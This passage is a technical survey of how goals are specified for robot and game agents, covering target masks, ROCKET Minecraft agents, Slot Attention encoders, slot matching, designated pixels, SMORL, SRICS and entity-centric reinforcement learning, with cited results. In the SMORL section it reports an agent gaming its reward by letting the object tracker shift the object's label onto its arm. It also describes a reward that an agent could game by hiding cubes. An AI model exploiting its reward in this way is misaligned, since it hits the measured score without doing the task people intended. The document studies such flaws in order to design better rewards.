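Other designs supply the missing information through extra inputs. Stone, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models*, mark an object with a single pixel of value 1.0. For a command that involves two objects, such as moving one near another, they mark the second with a pixel of value 0.5. The policy receives the verb as text. A person can then describe a destination as long as some object is already there.

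*RoboGround* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one mask for the object and another for the area where it should go. In simulated kitchen tasks whose instructions described an object's appearance, the robot touched the right object in 78.5% of trials and completed the task in 30.5%. With a similar policy but no masks, the figures were 49.5% and 13.8%. Even with masks, nearly half of all trials failed after the robot had touched the right object, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to poor grasps. A marked area is also less precise than a goal image, because it can show where on the table a mug should go but not which way the handle should point.

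A mask can have a more specific role than "object" or "destination". *RoboMP-DINOv2* (Qi and Yang, 2026) accepts an ordered list of masks, which might mark an object, a tool and a container. For each position in the list, the encoder learns a vector and adds it to the image features wherever that mask applies. The unmarked features remain, so the policy still receives information about unmarked obstacles. Across seven simulated settings, the method raised average success from 50.7% to 60.7% with objects in new positions, and from 41.0% to 59.7% in cluttered scenes.

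### Teaching a policy to use the mark

A policy that learns by copying demonstrations may ignore the mask if every training scene has only one target, because it can learn which object goes with which scene. *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by demonstrating the same scene several times with a different target marked each time. The policy then needs the mask to tell which actions are correct.

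They tested the idea on a simulated arm that had to put one of four blocks in a tray. With 200 demonstrations in each case, the policy succeeded in 96% of trials when the demonstrations repeated scenes with different targets, and in 63% when each scene had one target. A policy trained on the repeated scenes without masks succeeded in only 4%. Picking a block at random and handling it perfectly would give 25%, so this policy was probably also hurt by contradictory demonstrations that it couldn't tell apart.

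Zhao and colleagues then used masks to tell a simulated excavator where to dig. The mask covers a region of soil, which has no fixed outline and changes with every scoop. Over a sequence of scoops, the excavator removed 76.8% of a pile when trained on repeated scenes and 27.4% when trained with one target per scene.

### Marking the object in a different picture

A mark in the live view has to move whenever the camera moves, and nobody can mark an object that is out of sight. Researchers have tried to remove both limits in a series of Minecraft agents called ROCKET.

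*ROCKET-1* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first agent, which also receives a target mask as a fourth image channel. It needs a separate code for the type of interaction, because a mark on a block doesn't show whether to mine the block or walk up to it. To make training data from recordings of people playing, a program finds the moment when a player acts on an object, then tracks that object backwards through the video and marks it in the earlier frames. On 12 tasks, such as hunting a sheep in the right-hand pen but not the left, the agent succeeded in 95% of trials when a person supplied the marks and 82% when an AI model did. An agent given text instructions averaged 19%.

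ROCKET-1 is slow because it needs new masks frequently. *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, ROCKET-2, which appeared in 2025. A person marks the object once, in a picture taken from another viewpoint. The agent receives this picture, its mask, the type of interaction and its own unmarked camera view, and has to work out where the object is from its own position.

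The recordings already contain suitable training examples. Since the tracking program marks the same object throughout a clip, any frame that shows the object can serve as the marked picture for the rest of the clip. An agent trained only to copy the players' actions averaged 65% on three tasks. Training it to predict whether the object was in view as well raised the average to 71%, and training it also to predict the centre of the object in the agent's own view raised it to 94%.

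In one demonstration, a person marked a hay bale behind a house while the agent stood on the other side and could see only the house. The agent went around the house and found the bale. It uses the house as a landmark but, unlike an agent given a goal image, doesn't try to reproduce anything in the picture. A change in the light therefore matters only if it makes the place harder to recognise.

ROCKET-2 matched or beat ROCKET-1's best results on most of the 12 tasks while running three to six times faster. Those tasks test the new ability only lightly, because the marked picture came from the agent's own camera at the start and was replaced at fixed intervals. A better test was a simulated rescue contest, where the agent had to carry injured people to stretchers in a world it had never seen. It first received a picture with the victim marked, and later one with the stretcher marked. It succeeded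 in 38% of cases, compared with 26% for the organisers' own system.

When the marked picture came from a different game world, it shared no landmarks with the agent's world. In one such case, the agent explored until it found a similar-looking house. The same input can therefore lead the agent to a particular house or to another of the same kind, depending on whether it recognises the surroundings.

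In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained ROCKET-2 further by trial and error on about 100,000 automatically generated tasks. Its average success on these difficult tasks rose from 7% to 28%. On separate tasks where the target started out of sight, the new agent succeeded 48% of the time, while the older agents mostly failed.

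They also had the agent drive a small robot car, without training it on real images. The car had to find a ball behind a cardboard box, using a marked picture taken from above. The new agent succeeded in 8 of 12 trials and ROCKET-2 in 3. The new agent could recover after setting off in the wrong direction, but it still sometimes hit obstacles and often failed over longer distances. In Minecraft, it sometimes failed because the marked picture had too little in common with its own view, so it searched for the object until time ran out.

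## Does dividing a scene into objects limit what the goal asks for?

A target mask shows which object to act on but not where it should go. A goal image shows where the mug should go, but someone has to outline the mug in it. Object-centric encoders could do this instead. These networks encode an image as a fixed number of vectors, called slots, ideally one per object. A planner with a slot for the mug in both the current scene and the goal image could compare the two slots and ignore the arm.

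Most slot-based planners published in 2026 divide the scene into objects, but the goal still covers the whole scene because they compare every slot with its counterpart in the goal image and add up the differences.

### How Slot Attention divides an image

Most slot encoders build on Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). It takes the output of an ordinary image encoder, a grid of feature vectors that each describe a small area of the image and its position. It also takes K slots, whose starting values it draws at random from a single learned distribution. It then repeats these steps, usually for three rounds:

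1. Give every pair of a feature i and a slot j a score Mᵢⱼ, which is higher the better the two match. The score is the dot product of learned transformations of the two vectors, divided by the square root of their number of entries.
2. Turn each feature's scores into shares with a softmax over the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) ÷ [exp(Mᵢ₁) + … + exp(Mᵢₖ)].
3. For each slot, average the features in proportion to its shares of them: uⱼ = (a₁ⱼv₁ + … + aₙⱼvₙ) ÷ (a₁ⱼ + … + aₙⱼ), where vᵢ is another learned transformation of feature i.
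4. Feed uⱼ and the slot's old value into a small recurrent network, which outputs the slot's new value.

Suppose a feature from the mug scores 3 with one slot, 1 with another and 0 with a third. The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the slots get 84%, 11% and 4% of the feature. The averaging step then moves the first slot closer to the mug's features. In the next round, that slot scores higher with the rest of the mug, which leaves less of the mug for the other two. Locatello and colleagues compare the process to soft k-means, a standard method for clustering data points, but with a learned similarity measure and a learned update.

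The slots compete because each feature's shares add up to 1, so a larger share for one slot means smaller shares for the others. If the softmax ran only over the features, as in standard attention, two slots could both attend to the arm and no slot would have to represent the mug. The softmax over slots assigns every part of the image to one or more slots. Locatello and colleagues say they chose it to keep the module from ignoring parts of the input. That is useful for describing a scene, but a partial goal needs to leave parts of the image out.

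The averaging step also removes the bias of patch-based distances toward large objects. Slot Attention divides each slot's total by the sum of the shares that went into it, so the arm and the mug each become one vector, whatever their size in the image.

### From slots back to masks

A slot comes to hold an object through training, because these steps alone could also give it, say, the left half of the picture. Locatello and colleagues trained the encoder without labels or outlines, together with a decoder that had to rebuild the image from the slots.

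The decoder works on one slot at a time. It copies the slot's vector to every point of an empty grid and adds the coordinates of each point. A convolutional network then turns the grid into a colour picture and a map of mask scores. At each pixel, a softmax over the slots turns these scores into mask values that add up to 1. With cₖ(p) for the colour that slot k gives to pixel p and mₖ(p) for its mask value there, the rebuilt image is

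x(p) = m₁(p)c₁(p) + m₂(p)c₂(p) + … + m_K(p)c_K(p)

Each slot can hold only a limited description, and one coherent object is easier to describe than scattered pieces of several. On computer-generated images of up to six simple shapes, the resulting groups of pixels scored 98.8% for agreement with the true objects, leaving out the background. Random grouping would score about 0% and perfect grouping 100%. When Locatello and colleagues replaced Slot Attention with an ordinary network that output the same number of vectors, the score fell to 60.4%.

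These slot masks only assign pixels to slots, whereas a goal mask sets how much each part of the scene counts. For the table with the mug, bowl, arm and vase, an ideal encoder would produce five masks, including one for the background, that together cover the entire image.

### Particles keep position apart from appearance

A slot mixes an object's position, shape and colour into one vector. *Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses particles instead. Each particle stores an explicit image position, a width and height, a depth that determines what it covers, a transparency, and a short vector for the appearance of the small region around it. One extra particle describes the background.

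In principle, a planner could compare the positions of two particles and ignore their appearance, so that a change in the light on the mug would not count as a difference. Position is harder to separate from appearance in a slot. But Daniel and colleagues use goal images to train policies that imitate demonstrations, not to compute a goal distance, so their results don't test this kind of comparison.

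### Which slot goes with which?

A planner that compares slots has to match those that represent the same object. In the original Slot Attention, the mug may be in slot 1 for the present scene and slot 3 for the goal image. Locatello and colleagues proved that reordering the starting slots only reorders the output in the same way. This lets any slot represent any object, but a planner that compares slot 1 with slot 1 may be comparing the mug with the arm. The distance could then be large even when the scene matches the goal exactly. There are 24 ways to match four slots in one image with four in the other, and 5,040 ways to match seven with seven.

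One solution is to look for the best pairing each time. In *Slot-MPC*, Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) pair the predicted slots with the goal slots one to one, so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying them all. For example, suppose two predicted slots have these squared distances from two goal slots:

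| | Goal slot 1 | Goal slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted slot 1 | 50 | 4 |
| Predicted slot 2 | 9 | 60 |

Pairing the slots in order gives a total difference of 110, while pairing them crosswise gives 13, so the algorithm pairs them crosswise. The method works with any slot encoder and needs no extra training. But it matches slots only by resemblance, so it can mistake two similar objects for each other.

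*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) instead trains the encoder to keep the slots in a fixed order. It learns a separate starting vector for each slot and uses the same vectors for every image. During training, it averages the image features under each slot's mask. An extra training term makes these averages more alike for slots with the same number, across frames and recordings, and less alike for slots with different numbers. If slot 3 holds the block in one image, it should hold the block in the next, so the planner compares slot 3 with slot 3.

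This requires the same few objects to appear every time. Donninelli and Panizon train a separate model for each task, with two or four slots, and suggest explicit matching for scenes where the number or identity of objects varies. The extra training term may matter less than the fixed starting vectors. Without the term, the success rate for pushing a block fell only from 98.3% to 97.0%, although the masks overlapped more. That comparison used one training run of each version on a very simple scene.

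*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to match two sets of slots. It extracts one bank of 16 slots from a few reference frames and keeps it fixed. For the present scene, the predicted scene and the goal image, it produces only masks, which show where each slot's content appears. Each slot is the same vector in all three, so the slots are already paired. However, an object missing from the reference frames has no slot of its own.

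Since only the masks change, the planner needs a measure of how far apart two masks are. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly because, as with a fixed outline on the goal photo, the difference hardly changes until the masks start to overlap. Wen and colleagues add optimal transport, which measures how much of the mask has to move and how far. They use the square of the distance, so halving the distance cuts this measure to roughly a quarter. Their version also allows a mask to grow or shrink, with a penalty, because an arm may hide part of the mug.

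In 50 trials of the block-pushing task, planning with transport succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 82% for planning with the pixel difference alone. In a navigation task with unfamiliar room layouts, the success rates were 90% and 78%.

### The planning cost still includes every slot

Once the slots are in matching order, the planner can compute the goal distance. Write ŝₖ for slot k of the scene that the world model predicts at the end of a candidate plan, and gₖ for slot k of the goal image. Slot-MPC's cost is

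J = ‖ŝ₁ − g_π(1)‖² + ‖ŝ₂ − g_π(2)‖² + … + ‖ŝ_K − g_π(K)‖²

where π(k) is the goal slot that the Hungarian algorithm pairs with predicted slot k. GOLeWM's cost is

J = ‖ŝ₁ − g₁‖² + ‖ŝ₂ − g₂‖² + … + ‖ŝ_K − g_K‖²

Both papers write the cost as one squared distance between two tables of numbers, which expands to these sums. The sums differ only in the pairing. Neither has a weight like the mᵢ in the masked distance, so every weight is effectively 1.

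In the running example, suppose the encoder is perfect. It gives the mug, bowl, arm, vase and background one slot each, matches the slots correctly, and makes the squared distances between matched slots equal the squared distances in centimetres. The total squared distance to the goal is then 925 for plan A and 100 for plan B, the same as under the whole-scene distance, so the planner again picks plan B and leaves the mug 10 cm short. The totals don't change because the whole-scene distance in this example already measured each object separately.

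Slots make it easy to leave things out of the goal. Deleting the terms for the bowl and the arm would work like a goal mask, and the agent would choose plan A. But someone has to decide which terms to delete, because the slots contain no information about that. The mug and the bowl are both objects, and both change position between the two images. Training an encoder to rebuild images doesn't teach it which one matters, because that depends on what the person wants.

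Objects are also not always the right units to choose among. A change in the light affects every slot, including the mug's. Someone might care where the mug stands but not which way its handle points, and the same slot holds both facts. Deleting entire slots can't remove the lighting or the handle's direction from the goal without also removing the mug's position.

### Weights that nobody chose

In a trained system, the slots contribute unequally to the cost, even though the formula weights them equally. Donninelli and Panizon measured the variance of each slot's vector across 4,000 images from PushT, a simulated task in which a small round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The expected squared distance between a slot's vectors in two random images is twice this variance, so slots with higher variance typically add more to the cost.

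| What the slot mainly covers | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 100.84 | 61% |
| Pusher | 58.86 | 35% |
| Part of the block | 6.81 | 4% |
| Background | 0.01 | under 0.01% |

The background hardly counts, which is an advantage over a distance that averages over all patches. But the background never changes in these images, so the measurement can't show whether the system would ignore a change such as new lighting, which could shift the background slot.

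The cost therefore depends mostly on what moved in the training data, whether or not the user asked for it to move. In PushT, the robot is the pusher, and its slot contributes over a third of the total cost. A robot's arm moves in almost every recording, so this kind of encoder will probably make the arm prominent. In the mug example, the planner chooses plan A only if the arm and bowl count for less than about 11% as much as the mug.

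*Slot-JEPA* reports a similar result for a simulated robot arm. Wen and colleagues checked whether their goal distance fell as the gripper approached its pose in the goal image. The rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.89 across three cameras, where 1 would mean identical ordering, compared with 0.35 to 0.53 for a patch-based distance. This works well for a task whose goal images show the gripper exactly where it should be. But for someone who only wants the mug moved, the gripper's pose is irrelevant, and the *Slot-JEPA* distance tracks it more closely than the patch-based distance does.

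Slots also don't separate objects completely. Donninelli and Panizon trained linear models to predict positions from individual slots. The pusher's slot predicted the pusher's position with a correlation of 0.999, but it also predicted the block's position with a correlation of 0.873. Some of the second correlation may arise because a pusher is usually near the block it pushes, so the pusher's position helps predict the block's.

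A small neural network could predict the block's position from the background slot with a correlation of 0.986, even though the slot hardly varies. This supports the earlier doubt about leaks between patches, since information can evidently be easy to recover and still add almost nothing to a squared distance.

### What slots bring to planning

GOLeWM provides the cleanest comparison because the same trained model can plan in two ways. It can compare predicted slots with goal slots, or combine each set of slots into one vector for the whole scene and compare the vectors. Donninelli and Panizon trained three models for each task and tested each on 300 episodes, with the same search settings for both kinds of planning. The figures are success rates in percent.

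| Task | Planning over slots | Planning over one scene vector |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 99.8 | 89.8 |
| Bringing an arm to a given pose | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 96.1 | 88.1 |
| Moving a cube | 92.0 | 71.3 |
| Mean | 92.9 | 83.1 |

The gain of almost ten points may not come only from dividing the scene into objects, because the two kinds of planning use different prediction networks. Training also makes the scene vector spread its variation evenly over all its dimensions, while the slots can concentrate theirs on whatever moves. Slots alone did not produce the gain in a similar model that Donninelli and Panizon trained to rebuild images, as Locatello and colleagues had done. Planning over that model's slots succeeded in 82.3% of episodes, slightly less than planning over GOLeWM's scene vector.

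These tasks also contain almost nothing that a goal should leave out. Each goal image comes from the same recording as the starting image, 25 steps later, so every difference results from what the agent did in between. In PushT, as Wen and colleagues describe it, both the block and the pusher have to reach their places in the goal image, so a cost that includes everything that moves is exactly right. The 92.9% result shows that slots help a planner reach a whole-scene goal, but not how the planner would handle an irrelevant change in the goal image, such as a bowl that someone nudged before taking the photo.

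The most consistent benefit of slots is their small size. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compares slots with DINO-WM, an earlier planner that predicts and compares full grids of patch features. DINO-WM describes each moment with 196 vectors of 384 numbers, while the slot version uses six vectors of 128, including those for the robot's actions and position, or about 1% as many numbers. All the versions below plan on PushT.

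| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM with patches | 91.33% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 60.67% |
| Slots with a predictor that fills in all future slots jointly | 76.00% |
| The same, with some objects hidden during training | 88.67% |

Replacing patches with slots alone lowered the score by about 30 points. Predicting all the future slots jointly recovered half of that loss, and hiding objects during training recovered most of the rest. Nam and colleagues hide all but the earliest frame of an object's recent history, so the predictor has to infer where the object went from the behavior of the others. With this training, slots performed close to patches and planned more than eight times faster, taking 673 seconds for 50 trials instead of 5,763. The planner still compares all the slots with the goal, after Hungarian matching, so the goal still covers the whole scene and planning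 is faster because the description is shorter.

Whether slots match patches or beat them depends partly on what else the planner receives. In Nam and colleagues' test, both systems also received readings of the robot's own state. Donninelli and Panizon list a PushT score of 74.0% for DINO-WM when it has images alone, and 96.1% for GOLeWM.

Wen and colleagues tested Slot-JEPA on 108 reaching, picking, rotating and placing tasks with a simulated robot arm, and it succeeded in 93. The same predictor with patch features and a pixelwise distance succeeded in 63, even though its planner was given the target's true position until the gripper was within 30 cm of the target. Slot-JEPA had only the goal images. Because the representation and the distance changed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

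### Slot-MPC and the copied policy

Slot-MPC is tested on the most realistic tasks of the planners that use the plain sum over slots, but its results are harder to interpret. It combines a slot-based world model with a policy that imitates expert demonstrations. The policy proposes a sequence of actions, which the planner adjusts in three small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the goal distance.

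Spieler and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, with 50 episodes each. The two simple tasks were pressing a button and pulling a lever. The two harder ones were stacking one block on another and placing a square nut on a peg.

| Version | Button | Lever | Stacking | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Slot-MPC | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| One scene vector instead of slots | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
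| Copied policy without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Planning without the copied policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| DINO-WM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Slots made little difference on the simple tasks but a large difference on the harder ones. Full Slot-MPC stacked the blocks in 21 of 50 episodes and placed the nut in 11, compared with 10 and 2 without slots. With so few episodes, the size of the gain is uncertain, but a gap on both tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

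Most of the success comes from the copied policy. On its own, it solved 18 of the stacking episodes and 9 of the peg episodes. Planning raised those counts to 21 and 11, and added nothing on the button and the lever. The policy learned from demonstrations of one task with one kind of ending, and it chooses actions from the slots of the current scene. It never receives the goal image, so its results can't show how well a slot-based goal distance works.

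This also complicates the comparison between slots and a single scene vector. Removing the slots changed the policy's input as well as the planner's, and Spieler and colleagues don't give a score for a policy that copies the demonstrations using the scene vector, without planning. Slots may simply have made the demonstrations easier to copy, because a network can then read the positions of two blocks separately without having to disentangle them first.

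DINO-WM's score of zero on every task is weak evidence for slots. DINO-WM had no copied policy to start from, and without that policy Slot-MPC also scored zero on both harder tasks. The test also required complete tasks, while DINO-WM is usually tested on goals only 25 steps ahead. With goals that close, DINO-WM reached 56% of the button goals and 10% of the lever goals. Slot-MPC, still using its policy, reached 80% and 86%.

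The difference in speed is more convincing. Slot-MPC took about 0.4 seconds per planning step, and DINO-WM took about 144. Part of the difference is because Slot-MPC adjusts a single plan instead of sampling many, but a version that sampled its plans still took only 4 to 5 seconds.

On the stacking task, Slot-MPC's four slots represented the background, the gripper and the two cubes, and the cost included all four. A person who asks for one block on top of another probably doesn't care where the gripper ends up, but whenever the planner adjusts the copied actions, it also optimizes for the gripper's position in the target image.

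### Choosing takes information from outside the slots

An agent can learn which slots matter from feedback on its performance. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) presents COMET, a system that learns from rewards and has no goal image. COMET computes a relevance score αₖ between 0 and 1 for each slot k. When it chooses an action or estimates future reward, it multiplies its attention to slot k by αₖ and rescales the results. A slot with a score of 0 then has no influence on the choice. The world model still predicts every slot, so COMET narrows its description of the scene only for the decision.

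COMET's encoder stays frozen while the agent learns, so the slots don't change. Only the scores do, depending on which objects help predict rewards and good actions. Vakhitov and colleagues caution that the scores are learned weights and don't identify true causes. An object could get a high score because it usually appears near the one that matters.

Slot-JEPA uses the images themselves to give more weight to slots whose masks have to change most. This reduces the weight on the background but not on the bowl or the arm. A reward could in principle distinguish the bowl from the mug, because moving the bowl would bring no reward. But COMET needs many rewarded attempts to learn this for one task, and a person who provides a new photo has usually provided no such attempts.

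## How can a goal be set for some objects and not others?

The quickest way to choose which objects a goal applies to is to let a person point at them. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016), the person clicks on a pixel of a mug in the robot's current camera image, then on the spot where that pixel should end up. Finn and Levine call the first point a designated pixel.

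Their system has no slots or particles. Its world model, trained on 50,000 recorded pushes by ten robot arms, predicts how each part of the image will shift under a sequence of actions. For each candidate plan, the planner starts with a probability of 1 at the clicked pixel and applies the predicted shifts one step at a time, producing a map of where that point on the mug could be afterward. It then picks the plan most likely to put the point at the chosen spot. The model still predicts the whole scene, but only the clicked point affects which plan is chosen.

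On short pushes with unfamiliar objects, the designated pixel started an average of 5.1 pixels from its destination and ended 2.5 pixels away. When the gripper simply moved in a straight line from the designated pixel to its destination, the pixel ended 3.2 pixels away.

The score gave little guidance over longer distances, because almost every plan has a near-zero chance of putting the pixel exactly on a distant spot. *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2017) replaced the probability with the expected distance to the goal. If a plan has a 70% chance of leaving the pixel 2 pixels away and a 30% chance of leaving it 10 away, its expected distance is 4.4. With the same world model, this change cut the average final error on familiar objects from 25.9 pixels to 9.2.

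### Marking what must stay still

A designated pixel can also protect an object if its destination is set to its current position. In the running example, the person would click on the mug and its new place, then click twice on the same point on the vase. The planner adds the expected distances for both pixels, which is similar to using a goal mask that gives the mug and the vase a weight of 1 each.

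Ebert and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to push one object to the far side of another without disturbing the second. The gripper often hides the second object on the way, and the older world model then predicted that the hidden pixel would move with the arm. The new model can copy hidden parts of the scene back from the first image once the arm has passed. With unfamiliar objects, it brought the target 10.6 pixels closer to its destination and shifted the protected object by 1.5 pixels. The older model shifted the protected object by only 1.1 pixels, but it hardly moved the target.

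The protection covers only what the person marks. Ebert and colleagues report that the robot did well in clutter as long as the object had a free path, but could not find a way around an unmarked obstacle. They attribute this failure to the model's predictions becoming very uncertain when a pushed object hits another.

In *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), a person can still use a goal image by marking the object in it as well as in the starting view. A second network finds the marked points again in each new camera image, and the planner ignores the rest of both pictures. Finding the points again raised success on long pushes from 20% to 66%. When the planner compared whole images instead, it often matched the arm and ignored smaller objects, as in the mug example.

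If the robot loses track of the designated pixel, it can end up pursuing a different goal. In one of Finn and Levine's tests, the arm covered the object, the designated pixel ended up on the arm, and the robot moved its arm to the destination. In another test, the robot had to leave a can alone, but the arm hid the can, the can's estimated position drifted, and the arm later bumped into the can.

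### One object at a time

An object-centric encoder makes it possible to choose a whole object instead of a point. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) presents SMORL, an agent whose goal is always a single object. Its encoder describes each object's position and size separately from its appearance.

During training, SMORL picks a random object from the first image of each attempt and a random place for it, and practises moving it there. To compute the reward, it looks for the object in the current image whose appearance is closest to that of the goal object. The reward is then

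r = −(distance between that object's position and the goal position)

If nothing looks similar enough, the agent receives a fixed penalty instead. No other object counts toward the reward, although the policy receives all of them as input.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues first relied on the encoder to track each object from frame to frame, and only later matched objects by appearance. Under the first method, the agent learned to hold its arm exactly over the object until the tracker transferred the object's label to the arm, then move the arm to the goal and collect the reward. Finn and Levine's robot ran into the same mix-up by accident, but here the training rewarded it.

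At test time, SMORL turns an ordinary goal image into a list of objects. It works on one object for a fixed number of steps, moves on to the next one that is not yet in place, and keeps cycling until everything matches or time runs out. The goal therefore still covers the whole scene. Deleting the bowl and the arm from the list would leave a goal for the mug alone, but in the published tests SMORL worked through the full list.

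Placing objects one at a time makes learning easier. When both agents received true positions, a standard agent that had to place all the objects at once did about as well as SMORL with two objects. With three or four, it failed to rearrange any, while SMORL still could. Working from images, SMORL was clearly better than two whole-scene methods at rearranging two objects, but it was well behind an agent that received true positions.

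### When objects get in each other's way

Cycling through the list works if the robot can place each object without affecting the others. Zadaianchuk and colleagues state this assumption, and it fails in two ways.

One object can block another. Suppose a corridor on the table is just wide enough for one cube, and the goal image shows a red cube at the back and a green one in front. If the robot pushes the green cube in first, the red one can't get past, and the robot can't pull the green one out. An agent that picks the order at random will make this mistake half the time, and cycling through the objects again won't fix it.

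A later step can also undo an earlier one. Suppose the mug and the bowl should stand side by side. The robot places the mug, then pushes the bowl in from the wrong side and knocks the mug 10 cm away. While it works on the bowl, its reward depends only on the bowl, so hitting the mug does not lower it. SMORL will go back to the mug later, but moving it may dislodge the bowl, and the two steps can keep undoing each other until time runs out.

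If the robot's arm is on the list, this second problem is almost unavoidable, because placing anything else moves the arm out of its pose.

*Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* (Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang, 2021) tried to fix this with a system called SRICS. SRICS first learns from random movements which things affect which others, and draws a graph with arrows from cause to effect. For a mug on a table, the path runs from the robot's action to the arm to the mug. The arm may move because the agent needs it to move the mug, but everything off that path should stay still.

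SRICS adds this to the reward as a measure of selectivity. Until the object reaches its goal,

selectivity = movement of the chosen object ÷ (its movement + movement of everything else off the path)

r = −(distance to the goal) + α × (selectivity − 1)

where α sets how much selectivity matters. If the mug moves 4 cm in one step and the bowl moves 1 cm, the selectivity is 0.8 and the agent loses 0.2α. If only the mug and the arm move, it loses nothing. In effect, SRICS treats every object it doesn't need as a protected entity, like the household agent that treats unknown features as locked. The drawback is that the penalty also discourages the robot from pushing aside a bowl that nobody cares about.

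SRICS also uses the graph to decide the order, starting with the objects furthest from the action in the graph and leaving the arm until last, so it no longer has to disturb an arm that is already in place. With simulated pucks, SRICS beat SMORL, and the gap grew when a spring connected some of the pucks. Removing either the selectivity term or the ordering made SRICS significantly worse. With six objects of different shapes, SMORL did about as well as random movement, while SRICS still made progress. All these tests used true positions instead of images.

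The ordering wouldn't solve the corridor task, however. The arm can push either cube directly, so they are equally far from the action, and the graph gives no reason to start with the red one. Which cube to move first depends on where they both have to go.

### Taking all the goals into account at once

Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, give the policy the goals for all the objects together. Their encoder describes each camera image with 24 particles, and the policy processes them with attention in several stages:

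1. Each particle in the present scene gathers information from the other present particles, which can reveal, for example, that one cube is standing in another's path.
2. Each present particle then gathers information from the particles of the goal image. Those that look alike can have a strong influence on each other, so nobody has to match them beforehand.
3. The present particles exchange information again, now that each includes something about the goal.
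4. A final stage combines them into a single vector, from which a small network computes the action.

Because the second exchange happens after the goals are added, the policy can learn that the red cube must enter the corridor before the green one.

Haramati and colleagues built a version of SMORL with the same particles and compared the two on simulated cubes. The table shows how often all three cubes ended up in place, first with goals anywhere on the tabletop and then with goals that touch each other. All the agents trained with a reward based on the cubes' true positions, and none practised specifically on touching goals.

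| Agent and input | Goals anywhere | Touching goals |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-centric agent, true positions | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| SMORL, true positions | 93.2% | 71.6% |
| Entity-centric agent, images | 91.9% | 71.0% |

The second row shows most clearly how much the independence assumption hurts performance. SMORL had the true position of every object but still lost over 21 points when the cubes had to stand together, while the other agent lost 1.5. The image version lost about as much as SMORL, probably because small errors in position matter more when cubes touch. The paper describes the image version as marginally better than SMORL with true positions on this task, which is correct for the average share of cubes in place (88.3% against 86.3%) but not for complete successes. In the corridor task, the image version did far better than SMORL with true positions.

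When the cubes didn't interfere with each other, SMORL learned from fewer attempts, because it only had to learn to move one cube.

### A reward that leaves out the robot

A robot outside a simulator has no true positions to learn from, so Haramati and colleagues also designed a reward that uses only images. It is based on the Chamfer distance, a standard way to compare two sets of points that have no fixed pairing. For each particle in the current image, it finds the goal particle with the most similar appearance and measures how far apart the two are in the image. It then does the same from the goal particles to the current ones, and the reward is the negative sum of the two average distances.

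Several particles may cover one object, which would give that object more weight in a plain average. The reward therefore first averages over particles matched to the same goal particle, then averages the results. Suppose two particles on the red cube are 3 and 5 cm from the single red goal particle, and one particle on the green cube is 10 cm from its goal particle. A plain average gives 6 cm. Averaging the red particles first gives 4 cm for red and 10 cm for green, so the overall average is 7 cm and each cube counts equally.

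The particles' appearance only decides the pairing, so new lighting matters only if it leads to a wrong match.

The reward also excludes the arm. Haramati and colleagues spent five minutes labelling the particles in 20 images and trained a small classifier to separate the cubes from everything else. Only particles it classifies as cubes enter the reward. As in ROLL, the policy still receives the arm as input. The same classifier could presumably exclude the bowl, but whoever trains the agent makes that choice, not the person who later supplies a goal image.

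If the reward counted only the objects found in the image, the agent could improve its score by pushing a cube off the table or hiding it from the camera. To prevent this, Haramati and colleagues subtract a penalty whenever a particle has no match that looks similar enough.

The image-based reward worked much less well than true positions. In this table, every agent acts from images:

| Cubes | SMORL, image reward | Entity-centric agent, image reward | Entity-centric agent, true-position reward |
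|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.8% | 76.5% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 58.0% | 91.9% |

SMORL was ahead with two cubes. The entity-centric agent was ahead with three, but its results there varied by about nine points between training runs. Haramati and colleagues blame noise and hidden cubes. The more cubes the reward depends on, the more likely at least one is hidden behind another cube or the arm. SMORL's reward requires only one cube to be visible, so a narrower goal can also be more reliable.

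### More objects than in training

Attention accepts any number of particles, so an agent trained on three cubes can run with more. The entity-centric agent, trained with true-position rewards on three cubes in varying colours, placed all three in 83.8% of trials. Success fell to 72.3% with four cubes, 57.0% with five and 39.8% with six. Complete success is a strict measure for so many objects, and with six cubes the agent still put 83% of them in place on average. An agent trained on only two cubes did much worse when a third was added, perhaps because it had encountered too few situations in which cubes interfere with each other.

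The goal image and the scene don't need to contain the same objects. In one demonstration, the goal image showed three cubes of different colours and the table held twelve, four of each colour. The agent gathered the cubes of each colour around the position that colour had in the goal image. In another, the goal image included cubes that weren't on the table, and the agent ignored them and placed the rest. A partial goal requires the reverse, where the scene contains an object, such as a bowl, that the goal image leaves out.

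### Intermediate goals that move one object

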